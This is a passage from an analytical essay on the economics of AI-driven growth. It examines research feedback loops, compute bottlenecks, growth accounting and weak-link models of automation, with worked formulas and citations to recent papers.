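In the last row, AI progress is already accelerating by itself. That row probably overstates the return to research and understates the threshold, because research effort has lately grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. The response of 6.5 is also uncertain, because it comes from adding computing power and applies to algorithms only if a better algorithm has the same effect as a proportional increase in chips.

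Sceptics and believers both use this model. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the calculation above, a loop as weak as he describes would give a speed-up of only about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points, much less than Anthropic's staff believe they get. Chan and colleagues cite the same model but think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

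The trend favours Chan and colleagues. An average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could hardly write a working program. The calibration is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak between early 2025 and mid-2026, but poor evidence about its strength in 2027.

### When AI does most of the research

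A feedback loop that is too weak to speed up progress now could become strong enough once AI does nearly all the work. Chan and colleagues consider full automation, in which better software directly means more or better researchers. Progress then speeds up if $r$ is above one, where $r$ is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9.

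Software improvements currently double efficiency about every 4.5 months. One projection uses the average of the three estimates and assumes that nothing else slows progress. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, which would take around 17 months, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today.

The same formula gives infinite progress less than two months later, so it must fail at some point, and nobody knows whether that point comes before or after the tenfold speed-up. For two of the three research areas, the uncertainty range also includes values of $r$ below one, at which progress would fade. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to algorithms may have come from chips.

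*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the more basic objection that models like this treat researchers as interchangeable, so that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, who works at the research group GovAI, instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people.

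In his model, an explosion requires AI both to learn new tasks and to get cheaper fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If AI only gets cheaper to run, it does a huge amount of the work it can already do, but overall progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If it only learns new tasks, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more of them, leaving less computing power for each.

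Tadepalli estimates AI's learning of new tasks from METR's tests, which measure the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Both returns must exceed one, and he finds 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 for getting cheaper.

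Both figures are very uncertain. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws led to an explosion, although he warns that this is not the probability of one. The result depended most on how fast AI of a fixed standard gets cheaper. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for cost reductions led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion is more likely to fail because AI stays too expensive to run in large numbers, so that cost is more important to watch than the new abilities news reports dwell on. The model doesn't conflict with the 15% calculation, because it concerns where progress ends up after many rounds of improvement, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's recent strength. A serious gap in the model is that it leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments.

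### Experiments as a weak link

A researcher with a promising idea usually has to train a model to find out whether it works, and training takes chips. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting. How much this matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments, which is a question about the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. The standard formula for combining computing power $K$ and research labour $L$ into research input $F$, with equal shares, is

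$$F = \left[\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

With one unit of each input, $F = 1$. If $\sigma$ is below one, $\rho$ is negative, so as $L$ grows without limit, $L^\rho$ shrinks towards zero and $F$ approaches a ceiling of $2^{-1/\rho}$. With $\sigma = 0.7$, $\rho$ is about −0.43 and the ceiling is about 5. Unlimited researchers would raise research input only about fivefold, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

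| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible rise in research input |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The figure of 0.7 comes from a study of workers and machinery in American factories. Epoch AI used it to argue that a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, replied in detail in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

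Part of the reply is that the factory data may not apply to AI research. Economists estimate $\sigma$ from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changes about twofold, whereas an explosion would change the ratio of researchers to chips by many factors of ten. The factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Estimates of $\sigma$ tend to rise over longer periods, as firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A very fast AI workforce might reorganise in this way within weeks.

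Forethought also argues that the true limit is the number of experiments, which can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality. Over the past decade, the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer experiments close to their size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a strong reply to the objection that only experiments of that size are informative, although the number of researchers was also rising quickly and may have made up for the decline.

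The weakest part of the reply is the claim that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible, which rests on thought experiments and conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help. On balance, Forethought puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of chips would matter only late in an explosion. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which combines chips and algorithms, could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. At the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues cite, this would take four to five years. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also from Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

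Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so laboratories should have moved heavily towards chips if they could easily use them in place of researchers. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that a fixed stock of chips puts no ceiling on research.

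The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10 when Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of experiments. A test that was informative for a small model in 2016 might reveal little about a giant one in 2024, so they counted how many experiments each laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research goes on. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have started an explosion by themselves.

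These two results are too far apart to support a conclusion, and they rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

A fixed stock of chips might also limit which discoveries are useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. If no one adds chips, AI might invent algorithms that no existing data centre is big enough to exploit. But laboratories may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year. An AI told to work with existing chips might look for different algorithms and find better ones for small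 runs.

### Working in parallel and waiting for results

More researchers help only if they have different things to do. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because someone has to identify the changes, make them and test them, usually over several rounds. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI and one of Cunningham's co-authors.

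Most growth models allow for some duplicated work but assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell instead limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. This limit rises as people develop better ways of dividing up and combining work. If it rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, it changes nothing. If it rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, automation speeds up growth without ever causing an explosion. Estimates of $r$ above one therefore don't prove an explosion would follow.

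AIs that do research should be easier to organise than human researchers, since a new copy can start with everything the existing copies have learned. But copies of the same model also share blind spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

There is little evidence on where the limit lies. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Money spent on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. The AI results come from a single run, and they track progress as spending rises, which doesn't distinguish poor teamwork from a shortage of good ideas. Trammell suggests separating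 the two by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem and deadline.

Each round of improvement also takes time, which Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that a minimum generation time rules out an explosion in the strict sense, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. With such a minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains become. Earlier models missed this because they treated improvement as continuous.

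Ord concludes that growth is normally faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but still allows alarming growth within a year. Suppose each generation takes three months, about as long as some of the largest training runs now take, and squares a capability score that starts at 2. The score is 4 after the first generation, then 16, then 256, and 65,536 by the end of the year. Developers can also shorten the generations by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

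### Buying more chips

If experiments turn out to be a weak link, AI companies can still overcome it by spending more. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys the chips and data to make AI better still. The money could be a whole country's output or just one company's revenue. A company's revenue can grow many times over with little effect on GDP, so this loop could speed up AI research for some time while the wider economy changed little. The economists note that the loop is already operating.

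A feedback loop that depends on new data centres is slower than one made only of software, because it has to wait for factories, power supplies and building permits. Local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. AI companies still depend on investors to fund most of their spending. If their bills keep growing, sales of coding tools may not cover them, and companies will also need AI that is useful to hospitals, builders and shops. In that case, AI progress in research could not stay far ahead of change in the wider economy indefinitely.

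## Growth accounting: how much growth comes from research

Hospitals, builders and shops pay for far more work than research laboratories do. In a 2025 Epoch AI article on broad automation, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett conclude that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs. They were arguing against the heads of the leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have described AI's benefits mostly in terms of research, such as curing diseases. Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that AI's effect on science may "surpass everything else".

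Erdil and Barnett accept that if AI did all the world's research and nothing else, it would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth. They argue that automating all other work would add more. Research here means research in every industry, of which AI R&D is a small part.

If they are right that little growth comes from research, AI could take over research while output grew only somewhat faster than usual. But they expect AI to take over much ordinary work before it takes over research.

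### The accounts since 1988

Output per hour in American business grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Capital deepening accounts for about half of that, and TFP growth for 0.8 percentage points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of TFP growth to research funded by private firms, and Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for government-funded research. The total of 0.4 points is half of TFP growth and about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the remaining TFP growth to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

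The figure for government research comes from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023). The effect is hard to measure because Congress may vote more money for research when the economy is already doing well. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore picked out large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War that seemed unrelated to the state of the economy, and tracked productivity afterwards. Extra civilian research raised productivity, but the effect became clear only after eight to fifteen years. They found little evidence that military research had a lasting effect.

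An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* credited government research with a quarter of TFP growth, the share Erdil and Barnett used. In the December 2025 version, the share is a fifth. Both are averages for the whole postwar period. Government research has grown more slowly since the 1960s, so it may have contributed less since 1988.

The figure for private research covers only spillovers, the benefits to firms other than the one that paid, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* explains. If a drug company's discovery helps a rival design a better drug, the figure includes the rival's gain but not the company's own. Statisticians treat the company's own gain as the return on an asset, like the return on a machine, so they include it in capital deepening. The Bureau advises users to count both spillovers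 and firms' own gains. An index of firms' own gains, in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, rose from 96.9 in 1988 to 101.5 in 2024, or about 0.13% a year.

The right-hand column below adds this missing part and uses the averages for 1987–2024 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Percentage points a year | Erdil and Barnett | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.9 | 2.0 |
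| TFP growth | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Private research: gains to other firms | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Private research: gains to the firm that paid | left out | 0.13 |
| Government research | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| All research | 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Research as a share of growth | 21% | about 25% |

The correction is modest, but it weakens a check that Erdil and Barnett make on their own figures. They point out that capital deepening explains about five times as much growth as private research does, and that the United States also spends about five times as much on capital investment ($5 trillion a year) as on private research ($1 trillion). But their growth figure for private research consists entirely of benefits to other firms, which no firm has a reason to pay for, so the close match is partly luck.

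### Credit for new machines

A different method attributes about half of growth to research. In *A Semi-Endogenous Growth Perspective*, Charles Jones breaks down the growth in American output per person, which has been about 2% a year since the 1950s. He attributes 0.5 percentage points to education, 0.2 to a larger share of people having jobs, 0.3 to a better match between people and jobs as discrimination declined, and none to capital. The remaining 1.0 comes from new ideas, because the number of researchers rose as the population grew and a larger share of workers went into research.

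Jones gives capital no credit because it grew only as fast as output. On this view, firms could afford more machines because ideas had already made them more productive. Suppose a baker finds a way to make dough rise faster, earns more, and uses the money to buy a second oven. The Bureau would credit the second oven's bread to capital, while Jones would credit it to the idea.

If capital has a weight of one third, an idea that directly raises output by 1% ends up raising it by $1/(1-\tfrac13) = 1.5\%$ once investment has caught up. The same factor turns the half point in the table into about 0.75 points, or nearly 40% of growth.

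Jones's method is the better guide to the eventual effect of more research, since investment would follow, while the Bureau's is better for the first few years, before firms have bought the machines. But Jones's figure for research is partly an assumption, because he assigns to research all the growth left over after education, employment and better matching. That includes better management and learning on the job, which Erdil and Barnett count separately. He also suspects an error in the other direction, because official figures miss work that resembles research, such as starting a new firm.

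A reasonable estimate is that research accounts for between a quarter and a half of growth. This is more than Erdil and Barnett allow, but other causes still account for at least half.

### Twice the workers or twice the research

Shares of past growth do not directly show what AI would add in each use, so Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities. The elasticity of American output with respect to labour is about 0.6. They think the figure for research is about a fifth of that, or 0.12. Doubling each input would then have these effects:

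$$\text{labour: } 2^{0.6} \approx 1.52 \qquad \text{research: } 2^{0.12} \approx 1.09$$

If machines, buildings and technology stay fixed, doubling labour raises output by 52%. Doubling research, with labour and machines fixed, raises output by about 9% once the new ideas have come into use.

Erdil and Barnett also try a higher elasticity of 0.3, which would make the gain from doubling research 23%. This figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which estimates that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. In the paper's model, productivity growth equals the growth rate of research effort divided by $\beta$, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the whole economy $\beta$ is about 3.4, so the elasticity is $1/3.4 \approx 0.3$.

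This method credits research with all TFP growth, which Erdil and Barnett consider unsupported. Fernald and Jones, in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), also credit research with all of it and get 0.38, which would make the gain 30%. Both estimates are therefore closer to upper limits than to best guesses, yet are still well below the figure for labour.

The gains from research also take a long time to arrive. Jones calculates how quickly growth returns to normal after a disturbance. Suppose productivity is growing at 1% a year, $\beta$ is 3, and research effort suddenly doubles and stays at twice what it would otherwise have been. Growth jumps to 2%, then slows as the easier ideas run out. After 14 years it has fallen halfway back, to 1.5%, and productivity is only about 10% higher than it would have been, compared with an eventual gain of 26%. At best, the nurse near the data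 centre would get less than one extra percentage point of pay growth a year.

However, doubling labour requires far more AI than doubling research does. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. An AI workforce big enough to double the country's research labour would therefore add only about 5% to its total labour, which would raise output by about 3% ($1.05^{0.6} \approx 1.03$). If it worked in research instead, the same workforce might raise output by 9% or more, though somewhat less if laboratories and equipment did not grow with it.

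While capable AI is scarce or expensive, the country as a whole therefore gains more from using it for research than for broad automation. The argument for broad automation becomes much stronger once there is enough AI to double the workforce.

### Benefits that firms do not collect

Critics of this kind of accounting say that firms do too little research because most of the benefit goes to other people. The economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then carries on as before. It saves the 2.7% of output that it normally spends on research. But every later advance arrives a year late, so the country is 1.8% poorer in every future year. If people value next year's income 5% less than this year's, a dollar of research is worth

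$$\frac{0.018/0.05}{0.027} \approx 13 \text{ dollars}$$

This calculation assumes that research causes all growth. If we also count the cost of all the new machines that put ideas to use, the return drops to about $4. If instead the benefits take 20 years to arrive, it drops to about $5. These are still very good returns, but they are averages, and the next dollar of research may buy less than the average dollar.

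Erdil and Barnett concede that research could matter more than it appears to, because it also benefits other firms. But they argue that research is unlikely to explain most of the differences in productivity between countries and decades, because those differences have so many other causes. They also argue that firms have little reason to use their AI for research if they can't collect the benefits, so most AI will go to ordinary work even if society would gain more from discoveries.

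This is a good prediction of what a drug company or a carmaker would do, but it is less convincing for an AI company, which can keep a better training method secret and use it in its own next model.

### Far more research than before

American research effort has grown many times over since the 1930s, but all the evidence behind the research elasticities comes from research done by people. A LessWrong commenter on the Epoch AI article argued that Erdil and Barnett underestimate the effect of automating research, because many of the limits on research are human limits. A person can keep only about ten things in mind at once, can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day, and takes 28 years to become a scientist. AI might remove all of these limits, which adding more human researchers can't do.

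Erdil and Barnett point out that laboratory equipment, software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated parts of research without dramatically speeding up discovery. They take this as a sign that research tasks depend on one another, so speeding up a few helps only a little. But they wrote in 2025, when AI coding tools were much weaker than they are now. The history of partial automation is also weak evidence about what would happen if AI did every task.

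The labour figure would also be doubtful for an increase much larger than any in the past. If the elasticities stayed constant, a thousand times as much research would raise output about eightfold at the higher figure of 0.3, and a thousand times as much labour would raise it 63-fold. Nobody has observed anything close to either change. The 63-fold rise is especially hard to believe, because a thousand workers would be sharing the tools and floor space that one worker uses now. Extrapolating this far therefore makes the ratio of five to one much less certain, but it doesn't favour either research or ordinary work.

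### The value of a cure

Another objection is that output is the wrong measure. One reader of the Epoch AI article asked Barnett whether curing all disease and solving ageing would not be worth more to him personally. Jones and Summers make the related point that improving health is one of the main aims of research, yet GDP per person hardly reflects longer or healthier lives.

Barnett answered that technological progress involves more than formal research. Discovering a new drug requires laboratories, power, instruments and technicians, and getting it to patients requires factories and clinics. Automating that surrounding work would also speed up cures. He restated the claim in terms of elasticities, arguing that automating research alone would raise output by significantly less than automating labour across the rest of the economy.

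The reply is correct about how cures reach patients, but it doesn't answer the objection. An elasticity of output can't measure how much a cure is worth to people who would otherwise have died. Research could add less to GDP than broad automation does and still add more to human welfare.

### The medical scientist's tasks

The growth accounting covers how much AI would be worth in different jobs, and Erdil and Barnett make a separate argument about which jobs AI can do first. People who expect AI to automate research early often assume that research is mostly reasoning, which is what AI does best. To test this assumption, Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged whether reasoning alone, including writing and coding, would be enough for each.

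Erdil and Barnett judged that reasoning alone was enough for six of the scientist's 14 tasks, including writing articles, applying for grants and advising physicians. The other eight include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. Of the five most important tasks, only standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures needed reasoning alone. If all 14 tasks took equally long and AI did the six reasoning tasks instantly, the scientist would work only $14/8 = 1.75$ times as fast. Erdil and Barnett then had the AI model GPT-4.5 classify the tasks in 12 research occupations, and again much of the work required physical presence or complicated use of computers.

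Erdil and Barnett could have judged several of these tasks differently. For example, they count planning and directing a study of a disease as more than reasoning, but teaching laboratory procedures as reasoning alone.

The more serious difficulty is that ordinary jobs may be no easier to automate. In other work by Barnett, which *Comment on Barnett (2025)* summarises, an AI model judged that people could do about 34% of the tasks in the whole economy remotely. The medical scientist's six of 14 tasks come to 43%, even though remote work is the easier standard to meet, because it includes tasks that need complicated software as well as reasoning. The two percentages come from different methods, so the gap may not mean much. Still, they are no evidence that a medical scientist, who works at a laboratory bench, is harder to automate than the average worker.

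### Waves of automation before automated research

Erdil and Barnett combine their value and task arguments to predict that AI will gradually learn more kinds of work, mostly because companies build more computing infrastructure and only partly because of better algorithms. They expect firms to use it for one kind of job after another over several years or even decades. Large numbers of people will lose their jobs, and public opinion about AI will change profoundly. They expect all this to happen before AI can fully replace researchers, and before economic growth or medical progress speeds up dramatically.

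They expect growth to accelerate eventually, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more, as a much larger economy reinvests its output. Most of that acceleration would still come from ordinary work. They advise AI companies that software able to use a browser and do office work will earn more than an AI that is a scientific genius. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are already doing the opposite by automating their own jobs first.

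The prediction is about full automation, so research could speed up a lot before then. If AI did nine tenths of a researcher's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research could go ten times as fast with no researcher fully replaced. Broad automation could also be well under way in call centres when it had hardly begun in hospitals and on building sites. So even if Erdil and Barnett are right that full automation of research comes late, AI research could still speed up far more than the wider economy before then.

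### Why AI research may be different

AI research is an attractive early target for automation, partly because it doesn't involve handling physical samples such as tissue. AI researchers' salaries are very high, so replacing them saves money even if the AI is expensive to run. They can try many ideas and keep the few that succeed, whereas a surgeon has to be right nearly every time. No regulator requires a human to do the work. AI companies also understand this job better than any other, and they have years of records of their own code and experiments to train on.

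Erdil and Barnett reply that even AI research takes more than reasoning, and they expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to cut short any speed-up. The need to manage long projects is a reason to expect some delay, but not a reason to expect AI to master the work of a shop, a clinic or a construction site before it masters AI research, because that work also requires long-term organisation, as well as physical labour.

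The economy-wide elasticity is also a poor guide to research on AI. Bloom and colleagues found that $\beta$, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Historical estimates cited by Chan and colleagues imply that doubling research effort on AI software eventually makes it 2.3 to 3.7 times as efficient, compared with a 23% gain in output from doubling research effort in general. A large increase in AI research could therefore greatly improve AI but have little direct effect on national output.

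How long fast AI research leaves the wider economy little changed depends on what that research produces. In the historical growth accounts, research gives existing workers better tools and methods. AI research could instead produce AI systems that do the work themselves. The accounts would then record the gain as extra labour, which has an output elasticity of 0.6 (1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%). Erdil and Barnett treat automated research and broad automation as competing uses of AI, but automating AI research might be the quickest way to get AI that can do everything else. If the research mainly improves narrow capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, it won't add labour on that scale, and research's small historical contribution to growth remains a fair guide to how much output would rise.

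## Models of how AI capability becomes output

When AI can do some jobs for almost nothing, the effect on output depends on the jobs it can't do. A hospital whose paperwork costs nothing still needs nurses to wash patients and surgeons to operate, so it can treat only a few more people. In economists' models, growth under AI ranges from slightly faster than usual to infinite within six years. Most of that range comes from differences in how much the remaining human work limits output and how soon machines take it over.

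### A worked example of weak links

Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for how much output rises when some tasks become free but other essential tasks, the weak links, do not. It is simplest when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Let $y_i$ be the output of task $i$ relative to today, and $s_i$ its share of spending today. Total output $Y$, also relative to today, then satisfies

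$$\frac{1}{Y} = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{y_i}$$

Today every $y_i$ is 1 and the shares add up to 1, so $Y = 1$. Suppose AI does tasks worth 5% of spending in unlimited quantities at no cost. Their terms in the sum fall to zero, which leaves $1/Y = 0.95$, and output rises by 5.3%. Doing the same for tasks worth half of spending doubles output, and for tasks worth 95% of spending it multiplies output by 20.

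For any elasticity $\sigma$ below one, making a share $s$ of tasks free multiplies output by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share of tasks made free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 times | 1.05 times | 1.17 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The last few tasks to become free raise output the most. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, making the first 50% of tasks free doubles output, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. The gain depends just as much on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti suppose that work people could do from a computer makes up a third of GDP. Making that work free would raise output by less than a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3, but by half if it is 0.5.

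Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Most studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines find elasticities of 0.3 to 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower, because those studies include firms handing whole tasks over to machines. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. Computing power has become vastly cheaper since 2000, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If firms could easily substitute computing for other things, that share would have risen.

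Other economists choose higher values. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind Anthropic's economic scenarios, uses 0.5 and cites estimates that range from below one to above one. The weak-link argument fails if the true value is above one.

In the table, workers also stay in the same jobs. If the people who used to do the free half of the work moved to the other half and did it equally well, twice as many people would be doing the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would then rise fourfold instead of doubling. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to nurse, and how many years the retraining takes.

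### A forecast from seventy years of automation

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines have taken over human tasks. No statistical agency collects this data, so they asked Deep Research, an AI tool from OpenAI, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, people did about two thirds of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 19% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

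Jones and Tonetti combine these estimates with official productivity data and calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from machines taking over more tasks. If machines had been limited to the tasks they did in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth since then, however much they improved at those tasks.

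An AI tool's estimate of what machines did in car factories in 1957 is an unreliable basis for a forecast. The published instructions for the car industry direct the tool to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, which looks like a leftover from the agriculture instructions. When Jones and Tonetti halve the estimated rate of automation, the advantage of machines shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they warned that the ChatGPT estimates were the key weak link in their results. They projected that income per person in 2060 would be 19% above what steady growth would produce. By March the figure was 13%.

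In one of the March version's two main forecasts, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Jones and Tonetti tried different assumptions about whether machines can ever do the last few tasks, but these made no visible difference to the results for 75 years.

In the other forecast, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. However, the simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, twice the usual American rate, so the real economy would have to speed up a lot to follow this path. In the fastest case of a later version, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's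 *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises the paper.

The two forecasts differ in the strength of a feedback loop in which automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for its strength:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{\text{people's own improvement} + \dfrac{\text{automation rate}}{1-\sigma}}{\text{growth of total output}}$$

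Growth explodes if $\Phi$ is above one. With $\sigma = 0.3$, people improving by 0.5% a year and total output growing by 3%, the historical automation rate gives $\Phi = (0.5 + 1.43 \times 1.7)/3 \approx 1$. The computer industry's rate, about 4%, gives roughly 2. A more exact calculation puts the historical value at 0.95, at which growth would eventually settle at 19% a year. The forecast based on the historical rate is therefore conservative about when growth speeds up, but much less so about how fast it could eventually become.

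### Explosive growth within six years

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one research sector speeds up research in others, as when better software helps engineers design chips. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, where AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth goes to infinity within six years.

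Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of goods and tasks as the rest of the economy. In their model, AI therefore can't take over research before it takes over building work and nursing, which rules out fast progress in research alongside slow change elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues allow AI to take over software research first.

The two papers also rely on different evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti use the estimate for the whole economy, while Davidson and colleagues use the more favourable trends in AI.

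Weak links are harder to reconcile with the six-year result. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, perfect software that does a fixed 5% of the economy's work cannot make output explode. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would give output a one-time increase of 5.3%. Total output can therefore explode only if firms can easily use the automated tasks in place of the others, or if machines keep taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not overturn their result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast".

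Jones and Tonetti would agree with that conditional, since their model explodes when automation is fast enough. The two papers disagree about the speed of automation. The six-year result is good evidence that fast automation in one field could spread through the economy, but little evidence that machines will learn to do everything else that quickly.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor, an optimist, accepts the theory but rejects the forecast. The blogger argues that weak links hold growth back only while humans are the weak links, and expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. After that, shortages of energy and other inputs would be the main limits, and growth would reach at least 30% a year by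 2040.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused dementia patient at night. The blogger Bayesian Investor objects that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect AI that can learn many tasks at once. This is a fair criticism of the data, but the blogger's own timetable depends partly on METR's task-length tests. AI does those tests on a computer, so they are weak evidence about how soon a robot could rewire a house.

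### Machines that build machines

Growth could also speed up without any help from research, if machines could build more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare this possibility with the automation of research. Today, a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If machines could do all the work themselves, this shortage would disappear. In the simplest case, output is

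$$Y = AK + BL$$

where $K$ is the number of machines, $L$ is the number of workers, $B$ is what each worker produces, and $A$ is how many machines a machine can build in a year. If the economy reinvests a fraction $s$ of its output and a fraction $d$ of machines wear out each year, the number of machines eventually grows at a rate of $sA - d$. Suppose each machine can build one copy of itself a year, the economy reinvests 20% of its output, and 5% of machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 15% a year with no new inventions at all.

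Shortages of land and minerals would slow this growth, but perhaps not by much. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income today. If that share stayed at 5% and machines did all the work, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that technology improving by 1% a year would support output growth of $1/0.05 = 20\%$ a year. If people were still needed and capital received a third of income, the same improvement would support growth of about 1.5% a year. A resource that nothing could replace would eventually stop growth, but Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

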